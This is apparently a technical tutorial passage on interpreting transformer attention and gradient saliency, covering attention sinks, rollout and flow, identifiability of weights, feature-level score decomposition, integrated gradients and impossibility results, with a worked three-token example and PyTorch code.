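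According to a widely discussed explanation, set out in the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to one even when no position holds useful information. The head can then stay close to inactive only by putting its weight on a position with a short value vector. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case in Google's Gemma 7B, where one head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. Among the value vectors the paper plots for this head, the apostrophe's is the longest and the start token's is the shortest.

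Experiments with other attention formulas support this explanation. Gu and colleagues found no sinks when they trained models of up to one billion parameters that set each weight separately with a sigmoid function, without requiring the weights to sum to one.

The first position suits this role because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself, so its residual stream is the same whatever text follows. Within the first few layers of LLaMA 3, its residual-stream vector becomes far longer than all the others. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that normalisation then turns this vector into a nearly constant one, which gives heads a stable target. Gu and colleagues found that the resulting key is short but points in nearly the same direction as most queries, which is enough for a high attention score.

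Researchers disagree about whether the huge vectors cause the sinks. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) infers a direct link from Llama 2, where both appear at the same layer. But *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) cites experiments in which changing the normalisation suppressed the huge vectors but not the sinks. If that result holds, the vectors can produce sinks but aren't required for them. The same paper argues that a softmax transformer needs a sink for certain tasks that depend on a trigger, which fits the apostrophe head well.

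Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks also help by slowing the blending of vectors across positions, since too much blending over many layers would make the vectors nearly identical. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the model without the start token than with it, though some of that difference may come from running Gemma without a token it normally receives. They also predicted that larger models would have stronger sinks, and confirmed this for the Llama 3.1 family, where 80% of the heads in the largest model had a sink. Gu and colleagues had found this trend in only one of the five model families they compared, so it may not be general.

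Deleting the first column of a heatmap and rescaling the rest hides the start token's effect on the output. On the example head, this gives token B 0.75 and token C 0.25, which still ranks them the wrong way round. These would be the head's actual weights if it could not read the start token, and $y$ would rise from 0.35 to 1.75. The start token contributes nothing, but it keeps the other contributions small. Xiao and colleagues, who named the attention sink, saw the effect of losing it in whole models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that their models' predictions became drastically worse once the first few tokens dropped out of memory, and that keeping four of them restored performance.

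Some newer designs remove the need for a sink. OpenAI's gpt-oss models do this with the extra learned score. Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a number computed from the input, so the model can switch the head off. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) lists several more, including clipped attention and designs that separate the values from the sink.

These designs produce cleaner heatmaps, but not necessarily more informative ones. If the example head had a gate set to 0.1, its weights would be unchanged, but $y$ would be only 0.035. A large weight on the first token hints that a head in an ordinary model is idle, but in a gated model that information is in the gate, which researchers have to record separately.

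### The sign

Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether a position raised or lowered $y$. If token C's value effect were −4 instead of 4, the example head's weights would stay the same, but $y$ would be 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05. In GPT-2 small, some heads with similar attention patterns have opposite effects on the same logits.

The weights also don't depend on which output $y$ the researcher wants to explain. For a given prompt, each head has one attention pattern, whether $y$ is the logit of "Paris" or that of "London". Only the value effects depend on $y$.

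In *AttCAT*, Qiang, Pan and colleagues (2022) want an explanation to give each token both a size and a direction. They take the direction from the gradient of the output and use attention weights only as a multiplier.

### Positions are not words

A heatmap's axes are labeled with tokens, but after the first layer a head reads residual streams that already contain information from other positions. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, estimated how much of each position's vector in BERT still came from its own token. They compared the sizes of the vector's gradients with respect to every input token. The token's own median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. By the last two layers, another token had the largest share at 30% of positions.

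Brunner and colleagues also found that a simple linear map could identify the original token from 93% of the final vectors. The two results are compatible, because a token can still be identifiable from its vector when most of the vector's content comes from elsewhere. Labelling positions by their tokens is therefore reasonable for navigating a heatmap, but the labels don't show what information the head took from each position.

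In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found that a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. The word "a" itself doesn't explain this weight. An earlier head had moved information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of that "a", and the later head was responding to the mismatch between the two countries. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. When they substituted each of 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27.

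### Tracing attention through several layers

One could try to undo the mixing of positions in each layer by combining the attention patterns of all layers. Attention rollout, one of two methods Abnar and Zuidema proposed for this in 2020, averages the heads in each layer and multiplies the resulting matrices. Before multiplying, the usual recipe averages each matrix with the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector forward.

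Take a model with two layers and three positions, in which the last row of the second layer is the example head's. For the first layer, suppose that token B gives 0.6 to the start token and 0.4 to itself, and that token C gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. After averaging with the identity matrix, the rollout for the last position is

$$
\begin{pmatrix} 0.40 & 0.075 & 0.525 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.1 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}
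= \begin{pmatrix} 0.58 & 0.105 & 0.315 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

The start token, for example, gets 0.40 directly, 0.0225 through token B and 0.1575 through token C, for a total of 0.58. Without the identity matrix, it would get 0.92 and token C only 0.01. The result depends heavily on the weight given to the residual stream, and giving it half is a guess. Qiang and colleagues cite an estimate that the residual stream in BERT carries three times as much information as the attention heads.

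Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from the last position to each input. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, 0.075 can reach token B through B's own position and 0.1 through C's, for a total of 0.175. The start token gets 0.775 and token C gets 0.525. These totals can add up to more than one because the method considers each input separately.

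*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) reports a proof that attention flows are Shapley values and that raw attention weights cannot be. Shapley values come from game theory and divide a payoff fairly among players according to what each adds to every possible coalition. This gives attention flows a mathematical advantage, but the payoff being divided is flow through the attention graph, so the values explain that flow and not the model's output.

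Both methods also have the omissions described above. They leave out values, so the start token ranks highest in both calculations even if no head that attends to it copies anything from it. They leave out what the MLPs do to each position between attention layers. Their scores have no sign, and their maps are the same for every choice of $y$.

Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, replaced such fixed rules with a small network that learns to combine BERT's attention weights. On a hate-speech dataset, the words it picked as important matched human choices better than those picked by 13 other methods. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrongly chosen words, was 0.47, against 0.40 for the runner-up. For this test, the network had learned from word choices that a language model, calibrated on human examples, made on two other tasks. Since the score measures agreement with people,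 the result shows that attention weights can help predict what people find plausible.

Information flow routes, which Ferrando and Voita introduced in 2024, fix part of this. The method starts at the predicted token and works backwards, keeping only the connections that matter. It scores each connection by how close the vector it adds, which includes the value, is to the sum of all the vectors added at that point. It also treats MLPs as separate connections. For the contributions of the example head, the shares are 0% for the start token, 43% for token B and 57% for token C. The method needs only one forward pass, but its scores are unsigned, since a vector that points away from the sum scores zero. It also uses the attention weights without explaining where they came from.

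### Different weights, same output

A more basic problem is that a head's attention weights often can't be determined from its output and value vectors. Brunner and colleagues prove this, and call the weights "identifiable" when they can be determined this way.

The example head shows why, if one treats its value effects as one-number value vectors. Any weights must satisfy two equations: they sum to one, and they produce $y = 0.35$. With three unknowns and two equations, one degree of freedom remains, and all weights of the form

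$$(0.80 + 3t, \quad 0.15 - 4t, \quad 0.05 + t)$$

give the same output. With $t = -0.05$, the weights are 0.65, 0.35 and 0, and the head doesn't read token C at all. With $t = 0.0375$, they are 0.9125, 0 and 0.0875, and it doesn't read token B.

In a real head, the output gives one equation for each entry of the value vector. Other weights can produce the same output when the number of source positions exceeds the value dimension by at least two, unless the weights are so concentrated that none can change. In GPT-2 small and BERT, where value vectors have 64 entries, the threshold is 66 tokens.

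Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, this removed the peak on separator tokens in the middle layers, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues later found by measuring vector lengths. Effective attention can contain negative numbers and may not sum to one, so it is no longer a probability distribution. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) suggests a different correction that keeps the weights a probability distribution.

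The proof shows that later layers receive only the head's output, so nothing they do can depend on which of the equivalent sets of weights produced it. This does not make the recorded weights uncertain, since the model computed only one set. Equivalent sets can also differ in how much each token contributes to the output. In the example, all of $y$ comes from token B under one set and from token C under the other.

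The proof also doesn't show that the model could have produced the alternatives. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof ignores how weights arise. A head's weights are constrained because they come from the match between one query and the keys. A query with 64 entries has only 64 numbers to vary, however long the text is, so the head may be unable to produce most of the alternatives. The paper finds that with a softmax, identifiability depends strongly on the size of the keys. In a separate argument about trained models, some researchers have constructed alternative attention distributions that leave a model's predictions intact.

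### Why a head attends where it does

An attention pattern also doesn't show why a weight is high. Researchers have recently looked for the reason in the attention scores, which are easier to decompose than the weights. A score is a product of two residual-stream vectors with a fixed matrix between them. If each vector is a sum of meaningful parts, the score is a sum of terms, one for each pairing of a part from the first vector with a part from the second.

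The parts usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers call these vectors features, and many are active only on a recognisable kind of text, such as first names. Suppose the query position's vector is a sum of features $f_m$ with strengths $z_m$, and the source position's is a sum of features $f_n$ with strengths $z'_n$. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives, the score is then

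$$a_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_m \sum_n z_m z'_n \, f_m \, W_Q W_K^{\top} f_n^{\top} + \text{bias terms},$$

apart from an approximation for the normalisation and whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's earlier diagrams of the model's computations held attention patterns fixed. For the Aunt Sally prompt, those diagrams showed only that the model answered "Sally" because it had attended to "Sally". The new analysis showed that the heads responsible responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys at "Sally" in those heads, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted typical names for aunts instead.

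The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model seemed to answer without first recalling the banana's colour and comparing it with yellow. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and another group did so if they did not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

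Studies using other methods reach similar conclusions. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrained a model so that its heads read from fewer positions, then examined how it completes a sentence about the opposite of "large". Five query-key pairs accounted for 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small". Features for "opposite" and "large" drove the keys, which agrees with a similar case in Claude. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) also describes what the head does after reading, using rules in which a pair of features makes an output feature more or less likely.

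Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train and never reconstruct an activation perfectly, so some researchers use other methods to find the relevant parts. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) search for low-dimensional signals that earlier components write into a token and that a head then reads. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds interpretable directions in the space of queries and keys without training anything.

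Luger and colleagues partly explained the head that reacted to Ivory Coast through the geometry of its queries and keys. They wrote 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities are in the same country when one of them is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The head's matrices make a country's query point away from the keys of its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities elsewhere. However, many of the head's examples in ordinary text did not fit this rule, and the researchers consider the head only partly understood.

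All these methods explain scores, and a high score doesn't guarantee a high weight. A complete list of feature pairs for token B in the example head would add up to its score of 1.10, but it wouldn't explain token B's weight of 0.15, which also depends on the start token's score of 2.77. Without the start token, the same score of 1.10 would give token B a weight of 0.75. Kamath and colleagues can list the feature pairs for every position, including those that lower a score, but they have to search by hand for the pairs that determined how the weight was divided among positions.

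## What gradient saliency measures

Breaking an attention score into feature pairs can explain why a head attended to a position, but not whether this affected the prediction. Gradient saliency addresses the second question by working backwards from the output quantity $y$ to the individual tokens.

### One score per token

A token can't change by a small amount, because nothing lies between one vocabulary entry and the next. Embeddings are continuous, so researchers differentiate with respect to them instead. If token $j$ has the embedding $e_j$ with $d$ entries, its plain gradient is

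$$\nabla_{e_j} y = \left( \frac{\partial y}{\partial e_{j1}}, \dots, \frac{\partial y}{\partial e_{jd}} \right).$$

In GPT-2 small, this is a list of 768 derivatives for every token, and a heatmap has room for only one number. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, compare four ways of reducing the list. Suppose an embedding has just two entries, (1, 2), and its gradient is (3, −3):

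| Reduction | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (3 − 3) / 2 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute values (L1 norm) | 3 + 3 | 6 |
| Length (L2 norm) | √(9 + 9) | 4.24 |
| Dot product with the embedding (gradient times input) | 1 × 3 + 2 × (−3) | −3 |

The L2 norm of the gradient is the rate at which $y$ rises when the embedding moves in the direction that raises it fastest. The norm is never negative, so a token that lowers $y$ can get the same score as one that raises it. Gradient times input, $e_j \cdot \nabla_{e_j} y$, can be positive or negative. It estimates how much $y$ would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, and here it estimates that $y$ would rise by 3.

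The mean and the L1 norm also depend on the choice of coordinate axes. Rotating the embedding space and adjusting the model's matrices to match would change both scores, but the predictions (normalisation aside), the L2 norm and gradient times input would stay the same.

Lopardo and colleagues illustrate the differences by giving a sentiment classifier the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". All the gradient scores mark "questionable" as highly important, but only gradient times input shows that it counts against a positive classification. The attention weights rank "popular" highest, whether the researchers average them over heads or take the maximum.

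### The choice of output

Each saliency map is specific to one choice of $y$. Suppose the example head writes to the logits of two candidate tokens, P and Q. Its value effects for the start token, B and C are 0, 3 and 5 on the logit of P, and 0, 2 and 1 on the logit of Q. The value effects on the logit of P minus the logit of Q are then 0, 1 and 4, as in the original example.

For the logit of P alone, the contributions are 0, 0.45 and 0.25, so token B ranks first. For the logit of P minus the logit of Q, they are 0, 0.15 and 0.20, so token C ranks first. Token B raises both logits, so most of its effect cancels in the subtraction. Both maps are correct, but only the second helps explain why the model gives P a higher logit than Q.

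Differentiation is linear, so the signed map for P − Q is the map for P minus the map for Q. This no longer holds after the maps are reduced to norms or absolute values.

Using a probability as $y$ also distorts the map. If there are only two candidates and one has probability $p$, the gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the logit difference. At $p = 0.999$, that factor is about 0.001. A confident prediction therefore produces a fainter map than an uncertain one, even if both depend on their tokens in the same way.

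In *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) multiplied an image classifier's attention patterns by their gradients and found that the choice of output mattered. In pictures of two kinds of animal, signed gradients marked the target animal as positive and the other as negative, while absolute gradients highlighted both without distinguishing them. In pictures of one animal, the signed map for a single logit was hard to read until they included a second class in the comparison. The evidence is mostly example images, but it agrees with the arithmetic above.

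### The derivative through the softmax

To see what a saliency score contains, it helps to follow the backward pass through one head. The derivative of $y$ with respect to an attention weight is the value effect $g_j$. The next step back leads through the softmax, where one score affects every weight:

$$\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial a_j} = s_j(1 - s_j), \qquad \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial a_j} = -s_k s_j \quad (k \neq j).$$

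The chain rule adds up the effects of all these changes on $y$:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} = s_j (1 - s_j) g_j - \sum_{k \neq j} s_k s_j g_k = s_j \Big( g_j - \sum_k s_k g_k \Big) = s_j (g_j - y).$$

The last step works because the example head's $y$ is the weighted average of the value effects. In a full model, that average replaces $y$ in the formula. Edin and colleagues write the same derivative as $s_j \sum_k s_k (g_j - g_k)$, which makes the comparison between positions explicit. Raising a position's score increases $y$ only if that position's value effect is higher than the weighted average.

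For the example head, the three derivatives are

$$0.80\,(0 - 0.35) = -0.28, \quad 0.15\,(1 - 0.35) = 0.0975, \quad 0.05\,(4 - 0.35) = 0.1825.$$

The derivatives of $y$ with respect to the scores add up to zero, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. The start token's derivative is negative even though its value effect is zero, because a higher score for the start token would take weight away from B and C, which both raise $y$.

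The derivatives with respect to the weights are 0, 1 and 4. They describe raising one weight while the others stay fixed, which the head can't do by itself. The derivatives with respect to the scores also account for how raising one position's score lowers the other positions' weights.

### The value path and the key path

With the query held fixed, a source token's embedding reaches $y$ only through its value (the value path) and its key (the key path). Its gradient is therefore a sum of two terms:

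$$\nabla_{e_j} y = \underbrace{s_j \nabla_{e_j} g_j}_{\text{value path}} + \underbrace{s_j (g_j - y) \nabla_{e_j} a_j}_{\text{key path}}.$$

Lopardo and colleagues prove the corresponding formula for a classifier with one multi-head attention layer and no MLPs or residual connections. Both terms of the formula contain the attention weight, which explains why gradients and weights can correlate in this model. The value-path term also includes the layer that follows the head, so a token with a positive attention weight can get a negative score.

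If the embedding maps linearly to the score and the value effect, with no bias terms, then $e_j \cdot \nabla_{e_j} a_j = a_j$ and $e_j \cdot \nabla_{e_j} g_j = g_j$. Gradient times input becomes

$$e_j \cdot \nabla_{e_j} y = s_j g_j + a_j s_j (g_j - y).$$

The first term is the contribution. The second adds the effect of the key:

| Source position | Value path | Key path | Gradient times input |
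|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0 | 2.77 × (−0.28) | −0.776 |
| Token B | 0.15 | 1.10 × 0.0975 | 0.257 |
| Token C | 0.20 | 0 × 0.1825 | 0.200 |

Token B now ranks above token C, even though token C contributes more. Token C has the larger derivative with respect to its score, but that score happens to be zero, so the key path adds nothing.

That zero is arbitrary because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Suppose the embeddings made every score higher by 1. The weights, the contributions and $y$ would stay the same, but gradient times input would be −1.056, 0.355 and 0.383, and C would again outrank B. The order of B and C therefore depends on a constant that doesn't affect the output.

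The scores in the table also add up to −0.319, although $y$ is 0.35. Gradient times input treats the model as linear, but an attention head multiplies quantities that depend on the same embedding. Edin and colleagues give a simpler case in which one input feeds both the query and the key. With an input of 3 and weights of 4 and 5, the query is 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but gradient times input gives 360 because it counts the effect once through the query and again through the key.

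Normalisation causes a different error. Rescaling a vector before normalisation leaves the normalised vector unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the divisor. So if a head is the only route from a position to $y$, gradient times input for the vector before normalisation is almost exactly zero, even if the head depends heavily on that position. Deeper models have other routes, where the cancellation is less exact.

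Lopardo and colleagues also analyse LIME, which deletes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the outputs. For long texts, a token's LIME score is about 1.5 times the difference between its contribution and that of the placeholder that replaces it. The score has no separate key-path term, so it can differ from gradient times input even on a single layer.

### Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad

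A gradient can also be zero for an input that matters. For example, a function might rise from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stay at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the plain gradient and gradient times input are both zero, yet setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output by 1.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, addresses this by averaging the gradient along a path. The path is a straight line from a baseline input $e'$, which stands for missing information, to the actual input $e$:

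$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (e_j - e'_j) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_j} y\big(e' + t(e - e')\big)\, dt.$$

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest. Multiplying the average slope, 0.5, by the input gives the correct total of 1.

The scores always add up to $y(e) - y(e')$, a property called completeness. Computers approximate the integral with a limited number of steps, so comparing the scores' sum with this difference is a good way to check that there are enough steps.

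This code applies both methods to the example head, with the baseline at zero. It treats $a_j$ and $g_j$ as the inputs, which is equivalent here because both are linear in the embedding:

```python
import torch
a = torch.tensor([16., 3., 1.]).log()
g = torch.tensor([0., 1., 4.])

def grad_times_input(t):              # t = 0 is the baseline, t = 1 the input
    scores = (t * a).requires_grad_()
    effects = (t * g).requires_grad_()
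    y = (scores.softmax(dim=0) * effects).sum()
    d_scores, d_effects = torch.autograd.grad(y, (scores, effects))
    return a * d_scores + g * d_effects

print(grad_times_input(1.0))          # gradient times input
steps = (torch.arange(1000) + 0.5) / 1000
print(torch.stack([grad_times_input(t) for t in steps]).mean(dim=0))
```

The last line prints the integrated gradients, which appear here beside the other measures:

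| Measure | Start token | Token B | Token C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Contribution | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Derivative with respect to the weight | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Derivative with respect to the score | −0.28 | 0.0975 | 0.1825 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | −0.776 | 0.257 | 0.200 | −0.319 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | −0.587 | 0.283 | 0.654 | 0.350 |

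Token C gains the most because a zero baseline gives all three positions equal weight. Early on the path, the head weights C at about one third, far more than its actual 0.05.

The result depends on that baseline. Another baseline could keep the part of each embedding that produces the key and remove only the part that produces the value. The weights would then stay fixed along the path, and integrated gradients would equal the contributions, 0, 0.15 and 0.20. Both baselines give $y = 0$ and both sets of scores add up to 0.35, so completeness can't be used to choose between them, even though only the first gives the start token a nonzero score. In a language model, the zero vector is a questionable default because it usually isn't the embedding of any token.

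Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, examine how much methods that satisfy completeness can differ. They add two conditions. Sensitivity requires that an input which never affects the output scores zero, and linearity requires that the scores for a sum of functions equal the sums of the scores for each function. They prove that for smooth functions, every method with all three properties gives scores equal to the gradient times the difference between input and baseline, plus a remainder that depends on curvature. For a linear model the remainder is zero, so all such methods agree. The example head's softmax is far from linear, and for token C the remainder is 0.454, more than twice the token's gradient-times-input score.

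Taimeskhanov and Garreau also argue that these conditions are too restrictive to serve as a foundation. For example, completeness cannot hold for every baseline at once, because the same scores would have to add up to different totals. They instead keep only linearity and build scores from those of very simple functions, so the arbitrary choice is now which scores to give those functions.

SmoothGrad, which dates from 2017 as well, averages the gradient over several copies of the input with random noise:

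$$\mathrm{SmoothGrad}_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} \nabla_{e_j} y(e + \varepsilon_m).$$

SmoothGrad is meant to remove fluctuations in the gradient that disappear when the input moves slightly. It needs no baseline, but the researcher must choose the size of the noise $\varepsilon_m$. If the noise is too small, every copy stays on the same flat stretch and the average gradient is still zero, but if it is too large, most copies no longer resemble the input.

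### What a saliency map adds and what it hides

An attention pattern describes one head, whereas the gradient of $y$ with respect to a token's embedding accounts for every path from that token to $y$, through all layers, the MLPs and the normalisation. Unlike attention weights, the gradient also depends on the chosen output and, in a signed score, shows the direction of the effect.

The embedding gradient also avoids the problem that a position can hold information from other words. If an earlier head has moved information to another position, as in the Ivory Coast example, the gradient traces it back to the token it came from, provided the model's response along the way is not flat.

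A saliency score combines the effects of all these routes into one number. Suppose a token's embedding reaches $y$ through two heads, with a gradient-times-input score of 0.3 through one and −0.3 through the other. The saliency map gives the token a score of zero, the same as a token with no effect on $y$. A high score doesn't show whether the effect came through a particular head's value path, its key path or an MLP. Finding the route requires gradients at points inside the model.

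### Randomised models

A saliency map can look sensible without reflecting what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for this, called a sanity check. They replaced a trained model's weights with random ones, or trained the model on random labels, and compared the new maps with the original. Taimeskhanov and Garreau recount that some methods for images were independent of both the model and the data. Gradient times input also tended to behave like an edge detector, tracing outlines in the picture.

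The test assumes that a good explanation has to change when the learned computation does. This is reasonable, but a method can pass without explaining anything. For example, a program that used the model's weights to seed a random number generator would pass. A failed test also needs interpretation. Gradient times input contains the input itself, so we can expect its maps to look somewhat alike even when the computation changes. Maps also have little room to differ when the picture shows one object on an empty background.

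Gradients do better than attention weights when the randomisation test is applied to a single head. Randomising only $W_V$ changes the value effects and all the gradients that depend on them, but not the attention pattern. Randomising $W_Q$ and $W_K$ changes both the pattern and the gradients.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that every method that meets their three conditions may share the faults of gradient times input, because these methods differ from it only by the remainder. It is unclear how far this applies to text, since the edge-detector result concerns images.

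### Impossibility results

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) prove a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For moderately rich classes of models, such as neural networks, any complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The result covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a method derived from Shapley values.

For a function of one variable, a complete method's score depends only on the function's values at the baseline and the input, not on its slope. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. The functions $y = x$ and $y = 4x - 3x^2$ both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so a complete method must give $x$ a score of 1 in both cases. But a small increase in $x$ from the input raises the first function and lowers the second, whose slope there is −2.

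The plain gradient isn't complete, and it gets both signs right. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out using gradients to study very small changes, the one thing they measure directly. It also doesn't show that integrated gradients fails on a given prompt, only that a method *can* fail when nothing further is known about the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. In the example, a single evaluation at $x = 1.01$ would be enough.

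In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine whether an explanation reduces the complexity of the set of all functions that agree with a model's prediction at one point. They measure complexity by how well the functions can fit random labels. For differentiable functions in general, learning the plain gradient doesn't reduce this complexity, because a function can have any slope at one point and still take any values a tiny distance away.

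Gradients become informative if one knows that the function has small slopes and little curvature. They can also become informative if the explanation is guaranteed to hold throughout a neighbourhood of the input. Günther and colleagues conclude that without such knowledge or guarantees, current explanations of single predictions are "meaningless" for auditing. That seems too strong for interpretability research, where the slope at one input can be worth knowing and anyone with the weights can compute the gradient at nearby inputs. But it is a sound warning to outsiders who receive only the heatmap. Earlier experiments have shown that developers can even fine-tune a model to produce unreliable saliency maps.

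Other impossibility results rest on different assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scoring features one by one fails even for very simple functions if they contain a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups instead. This suits language, where "not" and "bad" may matter mainly as a pair.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Stability here means that rankings agree across separately trained models, which may rely on different features from the same correlated group. The result is a reason not to generalise from one model's saliency map to another's, but it matters less for explaining one particular model.

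### Evidence from large language models

A model that generates text makes a new prediction for every token, so each generated token has its own $y$ and its own saliency map. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, propose a method for this setting called Grad-ELLM. At each layer, it takes the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to the attention output, and combines it with the value vectors:

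$$H_j = \max\Big(0,\ \lambda_j \sum_c \frac{\partial y}{\partial o_c} v_{jc}\Big).$$

Here $c$ runs over the entries of the attention output $o$, and the sum is the value effect of position $j$, measured through all the later layers. Grad-ELLM therefore resembles the contribution $s_j g_j$, except that it discards negative results and replaces the attention weight with $\lambda_j$, the query-key match rescaled so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest 0. This rescaling avoids the extreme concentration of softmax weights.

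For the example head, the rescaled scores are 1, 0.40 and 0. The start token gets 0, token B gets 0.40 and token C gets 0, although C contributes the most. In a long prompt, rescaling reduces only the lowest-scoring position to 0, but it still changes the relative importance of the others.

Huang and Chan compared Grad-ELLM with older methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using three classification and two text-generation datasets. They randomly set token embeddings to zero, with probabilities that depended on the saliency scores, and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. "Sufficiency" measures how well the prediction is preserved when high-scoring tokens are more likely to be kept, and "comprehensiveness" measures how much it changes when those tokens are more likely to be zeroed.

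An earlier version of this test favored methods that left more of the text in place. On film reviews with Llama, random scores left an average of 80 words and plain gradients left 21. Random scores got the better sufficiency result, 0.132 against 0.087, only because the model saw more of the text. Huang and Chan corrected this by rescaling all scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words.

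With this correction, gradient methods beat random scores on sufficiency, but not by a wide margin. Plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients averaged about 0.50 on one model, compared with 0.43 for random scores, and 0.46 to 0.47 on the other, compared with 0.37. Raw attention from the last layer did about as well, at 0.49 and 0.46.

The comprehensiveness results were less consistent. On one model, the same three gradient methods scored 0.86 to 0.88, above the 0.78 for random scores. On the other model, none of them beat the 0.50 for random scores. Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models, but on the second its lead over random scores was only 0.02.

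Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the scored information, or removed that much when measuring comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need a lot of context or the methods rank the wrong tokens highest. Zeroed embeddings are also unlike the models' training inputs, so part of the measured change may be a reaction to unfamiliar input.

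These results concern the standard backward pass. Edin and colleagues report that modifying the backward pass to account for interactions between components gives more faithful token scores than existing gradient methods on several language models. The modification partly targets the softmax derivative, which can be close to zero even for an important attention score.

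## Gradients taken on attention weights and scores

A token's saliency score adds up the effects of every route from that token to $y$. To separate the routes, researchers take the derivative of $y$ with respect to the attention weights. This gives one number for each head, query position and source position. The attention patterns have the same layout, so researchers can multiply the two entry by entry.

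### Weight times gradient

The hooks saved both tensors earlier, so the product is `weights[name] * grads[name]`. For the example head, it equals the contributions of 0, 0.15 and 0.20. In a full model, the derivative also covers the later layers, and the product estimates how much $y$ would fall if the head's weight on a position became zero and its other weights stayed the same.

If the start token were blocked, a softmax head would instead pass its weight to other positions and $y$ would rise, but the token's product of zero does not reflect this rise. The product also treats the weights as fixed, so it leaves out the queries and keys that produced them. Finally, it scores positions rather than words, and above the first layer each position can mix information from several words, which is a problem for any attention pattern there.

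Qiang and colleagues object that methods of this kind ignore both the size of the feature vectors and the residual stream. The first objection applies more to raw attention weights than to the product of weight and gradient, since the value vector is part of the derivative. The second is correct, because these methods give no score to information that stays in the residual stream and never passes through a head. AttCAT, the method Qiang and colleagues propose, includes this information because it applies the gradient to each position's whole vector after every layer.

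### Discarding negative products

A heatmap over tokens needs one number per token, but BERT has 144 heads, and each token has a product of attention weight and gradient for every head and every position that attends to it. In *Grad-SAM*, Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021) set negative gradients to zero and then average all of these products. They argue that many attention weights in BERT are close to zero but have negative gradients, and that together these would obscure the few large positive products.

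To test this, they ranked the tokens in several ways, masked all but the top 20% in news articles and the top 30% in film reviews, and measured how well BERT still classified the text. The numbers are F1 scores, which were 0.942 for the full news articles and 0.957 for the full reviews.

| Tokens ranked by | News articles | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.855 | 0.837 |
| Gradient | 0.792 | 0.715 |
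| Weight × gradient | 0.778 | 0.743 |
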